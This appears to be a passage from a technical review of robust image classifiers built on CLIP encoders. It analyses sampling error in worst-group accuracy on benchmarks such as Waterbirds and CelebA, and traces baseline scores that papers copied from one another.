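A user with **200 labelled minority images** has about as many as the CelebA validation set, which includes 182 blond men. The user also needs labels for some images from the common groups, but those are easy to find. If there is a large training set with class labels, I would train PPA on it with fixed settings and save the 200 images for comparing finished classifiers such as zero-shot, PPA and DFR. DFR has to learn from the labelled images, so I would test it by five-fold cross-validation, which trains it on four fifths of them and tests it on the rest, five times over. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 200 images is about 2.5 points, so smaller differences shouldn't decide the choice. Without a separate training set, DFR is the obvious option.

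Finding 200 such images may take more work than training. About 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are on land, so someone would have to look through about 4,000 waterbirds. Checking only the images that PPA flags, of which 44% were actually waterbirds on land, would reduce that to about 450. But the flagged images are likely to be harder than average, so they are better for training than for estimating accuracy.

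A user with full model access should still start by training a balanced probe on stored embeddings, if some group labels are available. If the probe does well on every group, there is little reason to train the encoder. With PPA on ResNet-50, full fine-tuning brought no consistent gain over a linear probe. Training the encoder is more promising if the balanced probe fails on a group, as it might on medical scans unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

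In that case, it is better to save several checkpoints, fit a balanced last layer to each, and then choose between them. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training the encoder on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy differed by 12.2 points with the original last layers but by only 1.3 after refitting. On CelebA, refitting one saved checkpoint gave 86.9%, while choosing among several refitted checkpoints gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on which were saved. They ranked the refitted classifiers on the same validation images used to fit them, which can favour classifiers that overfit those images. A user with enough labels can avoid this by keeping some images aside for the ranking.

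## Sampling error and copied baselines in the comparisons

Many of the rankings quoted so far depend on differences of one or two points in worst-group accuracy. The worst group is often the smallest, so such a difference can amount to a few photographs. Some tables also mix numbers that different teams produced with different prompts, training settings or even encoders.

### How many images decide a score

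If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p, and the test set has n images of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy lies within two standard errors of the true one.

| Dataset | Smallest test group | Images | Value of one image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land (tied with waterbirds on water) | 642 | 0.16 points | 1.4 points at 84% |
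| CelebA | blond men | 180 | 0.56 points | 2.2 points at 90% |
| CheXpert | Black women without illness | 94 | 1.1 points | 4.8 points at 68% |
| MetaShift | outdoor cats | 65 | 1.5 points | 3.7 points at 90% |
| Living-17 | any of the finer animal classes | 50 | 2.0 points | 5.2 points at 84% |

The first four counts come from You and colleagues, and published scores are consistent with them. For example, Dai and Joshi report 61.37% on Waterbirds and 47.22% on CelebA for their ordinary probes, which match 394 of 642 and 85 of 180 to two decimal places.

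The count of 50 images for Living-17 is an inference. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, and Zhang and Ré's zero-shot scores on Living-17 (6.0%, 4.0%, 30.0% and 48.0%) are all multiples of 2%. The 6.0% would be three correct out of 50. Zhu and colleagues report 65.0% and 85.0% for PPA, their probe with guessed group labels. A single run on 50 images can't give these scores, but an average over two or four runs can.

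### What repeated runs leave out

When papers give error bars, these usually show the spread in accuracy across several training runs of the same classifier with different random seeds. The spread reflects variation in training but not in the choice of test photographs, which are the same for every run. If the 180 blond men in the test set happen to be easy to classify, accuracy on that group will be higher in every run.

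The appendix of Zhang and Ré shows how much the variation between runs can differ from the sampling error. It lists the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on Waterbirds as 49.8 ± 0.0%, because nothing in that classifier is random, but the standard error from having only 642 images is 2.0 points. For the plain adapter on Living-17, it lists 70.7 ± 0.9%. Three runs with 35, 35 and 36 correct answers out of 50 would give exactly those figures, so the entire spread may come from one image in one run. The standard error from the size of the group is 6.4 points, seven times the reported spread.

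### The lowest of many noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a classifier were truly 95% accurate on every one of Living-17's 68 finer classes, and each class had 50 test images, its expected worst-group accuracy under the binomial distribution would be about 86.5%. The classifier would appear to have a weak group when it has none.

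Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in measures of unfairness. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. Every measure they tried overstated the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group, and the error grew with the number of groups. For the variance between groups, they derive the size of the error. If Y_k is the measured accuracy of group k, and σ_k its standard error, then

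$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{variance of the } Y_k\right] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 .$$

If 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%, their measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points from sampling error alone.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, does not fix this, because each resample adds noise to scores that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated the example with 100 equal groups 1,000 times, and the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the true value of zero. After they subtracted the noise from both sources, the interval contained zero in 99.7% of the simulations. Their correction applies to the variance, not to a minimum such as worst-group accuracy. For that, one could use half the test images to find the worst group and the other half to measure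 its accuracy, but on Living-17 that leaves only 25 images per group.

The effect is small on Waterbirds. If both groups of waterbirds had a true accuracy of 84%, the lower of the two scores would average 83.2%. The score is nearly unbiased for a classifier with one clearly worst group, but it tends to be too low when accuracy is similar across groups, because any of them could score low by chance. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the benefit of methods that equalize accuracy across groups.

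### Which gaps are larger than the noise

The next table applies the formula to comparisons from earlier sections. The calculation assumes that each score comes from the smallest test group and that the two classifiers' errors are independent.

| Comparison | Worst-group accuracies | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA and contrastive adapter, Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.3% and 83.7% | 0.6 | 2.0 |
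| PPA and contrastive adapter, CelebA, ResNet-50 | 91.1% and 90.0% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| PPA and zero-shot, MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 90.8% and 86.2% | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Plain and contrastive adapter, Living-17, ResNet-50 | 70.7% and 62.0% | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| DFR and ordinary probe, Waterbirds, ViT | 85.7% and 72.3% | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| Contrastive and plain adapter, CelebA, ResNet-50 | 90.0% and 36.1% | 53.9 | 4.2 |
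| Zero-shot and ordinary probe, CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0% and 11.9% | 62.1 | 4.1 |

The first four gaps are smaller than their standard errors, and the last three are at least six times as large.

Assuming independence is pessimistic, because both classifiers are tested on the same images and will often misclassify the same ones. A better test uses only the images that exactly one classifier gets right. If the two are equally good, each of these images is equally likely to favor either one. The probability that six such images all favor the same classifier is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, and for five it is 6.3%. To pass the usual 5% threshold, one classifier must lead by at least six images, and by more if the other wins any. Six images amount to 0.9 percentage points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 3.3 on CelebA, 9.2 on MetaShift and 12 on Living-17.

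PPA's lead over the contrastive adapter is about four test images on Waterbirds and two on CelebA, too few for either lead to be significant even with the most favourable pattern of errors. If the worst group on Waterbirds was landbirds on water, which has 2,255 test images, the lead would be about 14 images, still well within the standard error for independent classifiers. The order also depends on tuning, since PPA falls a point below the contrastive adapter on Waterbirds if its correction strength is left at 1.

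Agreement across datasets can be informative even when no single gap is. The plain adapter beat the contrastive one on all five image datasets without a spurious attribute. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five only one time in 16. PPA beats the contrastive adapter in all eight combinations of dataset and encoder in Zhu and colleagues' tables. This is some evidence for PPA, though the eight results share test images and the adapter's scores come from other papers.

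Sampling error also can't explain why the two ResNet probes scored 61.4% and 7.9% on Waterbirds. The gap amounts to more than 340 birds, so it must come from the training or the encoder.

### Where the numbers in the PPA table come from

The main results table of Zhu and colleagues compares PPA with 14 baselines on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Most of the baselines' worst-group scores match those in older papers, so these are not new runs.

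| Rows | Waterbirds and CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, PPA | new | new |
| Ordinary probe, WiSE-FT | Zhang and Ré | no match found |
| Contrastive adapter | Zhang and Ré | You and colleagues |
| Group DRO, both spurious losses, DFR, AFR, JTT, *Correct-n-Contrast*, CFR | You and colleagues | You and colleagues |
| Corrected prompts | Chuang and colleagues | no match found |

For the eight methods in the fourth row, 47 of 48 worst-group scores match between the two papers after rounding. The exception is DFR on CelebA with ResNet-50, at 80.0% in one paper and 82.2% in the other. The contrastive adapter's weak MetaShift results were therefore measured once and reported in both papers.

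Copying published scores is common and saves compute, but readers may mistake differences in set-up for differences between methods. For example, the table lists WiSE-FT at 85.6% on CelebA with ResNet-50, alongside a probe at 11.9% and a zero-shot classifier at 55.0%, so averaging the two seems to gain 31 points over the better one. The real gain was 12 points, because the average used Zhang and Ré's zero-shot classifier, which is better than the one in the table. On Waterbirds, averaging seems to lose 4 points but actually made no difference.

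The ViT-L/14 column mixes two encoders. You et al. used the 336-pixel version, and Zhang and Ré used the standard one. So when PPA with ViT-L/14 beats Group DRO on CelebA or loses to it on Waterbirds, the two results probably come from different encoders as well as different methods. The trained parts also differ, since PPA fits a linear classifier, while the copied Group DRO result comes from training CLIP's final projection.

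The copied probe is also the starting point of PPA's ablation. Adding guessed groups without the size correction seems to raise accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 46 points, to 54.4%. But Zhu and colleagues got over 61% when they trained prompts and adapters by ERM themselves, so the 54.4% might not be an improvement over a probe trained with their own recipe.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues call CFR the previous state of the art and report that PPA beats it by 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.4 on CelebA with ResNet-50. In the same table, PPA beats the contrastive adapter by only 0.6 and 1.1 points.

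Copying can also introduce mistakes. On Living-17, the row that Zhu and colleagues label JTT contains the scores that Zhang and Ré report for DFR with upsampling, a related but different method. The scores match for both average and worst-group accuracy with both encoders. Zhang and Ré also report inconsistent scores for DFR on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. Their main text gives 63.9% with subsampling and 51.3% with upsampling, but their appendix swaps the two, so it is unclear which kind of balancing worked better.

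Other papers also reuse numbers. Zhang and Ré, for example, state that they took their scores for methods that retrain a whole ResNet-50 from the original publications. Phan and colleagues report the same zero-shot scores on Waterbirds as Yang and colleagues, with both ResNet-50 and the 336-pixel ViT. These matches are only weak evidence of copying, because a zero-shot classifier gives the same result every time if the prompts and images are the same.

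### Do the rankings survive a common protocol?

You and colleagues compared ten methods, including their own CFR, under one protocol. They froze both encoders, trained with the same optimiser for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. At least one result may still be copied from the paper by Yang and colleagues, which reports the same average and worst-group accuracy for the spurious image loss with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

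The methods ranked quite differently than in their original papers. In those papers, which trained ResNet-50 networks from ImageNet weights, AFR did better on Waterbirds than *Correct-n-Contrast* and JTT. On CLIP's ResNet-50, it came last of the three, about 13 points behind the other two. The contrastive adapter scored 14 points lower on Waterbirds and 26 points lower on CelebA than in its original paper. These drops put it behind CFR on both datasets and are much too large to be sampling error.

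However, they don't show that the original scores were wrong. A shared protocol can suit one method better than another, and this one came from the developers of the method that ranked first. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the one Zhang and Ré used. You et al. list settings for CFR, *Correct-n-Contrast*, JTT and Group DRO, but none specific to the contrastive adapter. Settling the ranking would require someone who developed none of these methods to tune each one separately, with the same number of trials.

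On MetaShift, the test set is too small to rank the methods. With ResNet-50, the scores correspond to 48 of the 65 outdoor cats for ERM, 50 for AFR, 51 for JTT, 53 for CFR and 54 for DFR. The largest difference, between ERM and DFR, is six cats, which would be barely significant if DFR correctly classified every cat that ERM did.

The larger patterns still held. ERM had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the trained methods on all four datasets with both encoders. The best method that trained on group labels beat the best one that didn't in all eight cases, though sometimes by less than a point. DFR beat ERM by 28 and 32 points on Waterbirds and by 29 and 62 on CelebA. Dai and Joshi, who ran both methods themselves, also found large gains on both datasets.

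The re-run also supports the finding that ordinary training hurts on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. You and colleagues tested CLIP before any training, and again after training its final projection by ERM:

| Worst-group accuracy | Before training | After ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 45.6% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 (336-pixel) | 54.4% | 57.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 52.8% |
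| CelebA, ViT-L/14 (336-pixel) | 70.6% | 23.3% |

On Waterbirds, both changes are within two standard errors. On CelebA, the drop is about 2.5 standard errors with ResNet-50 and about ten with the ViT.
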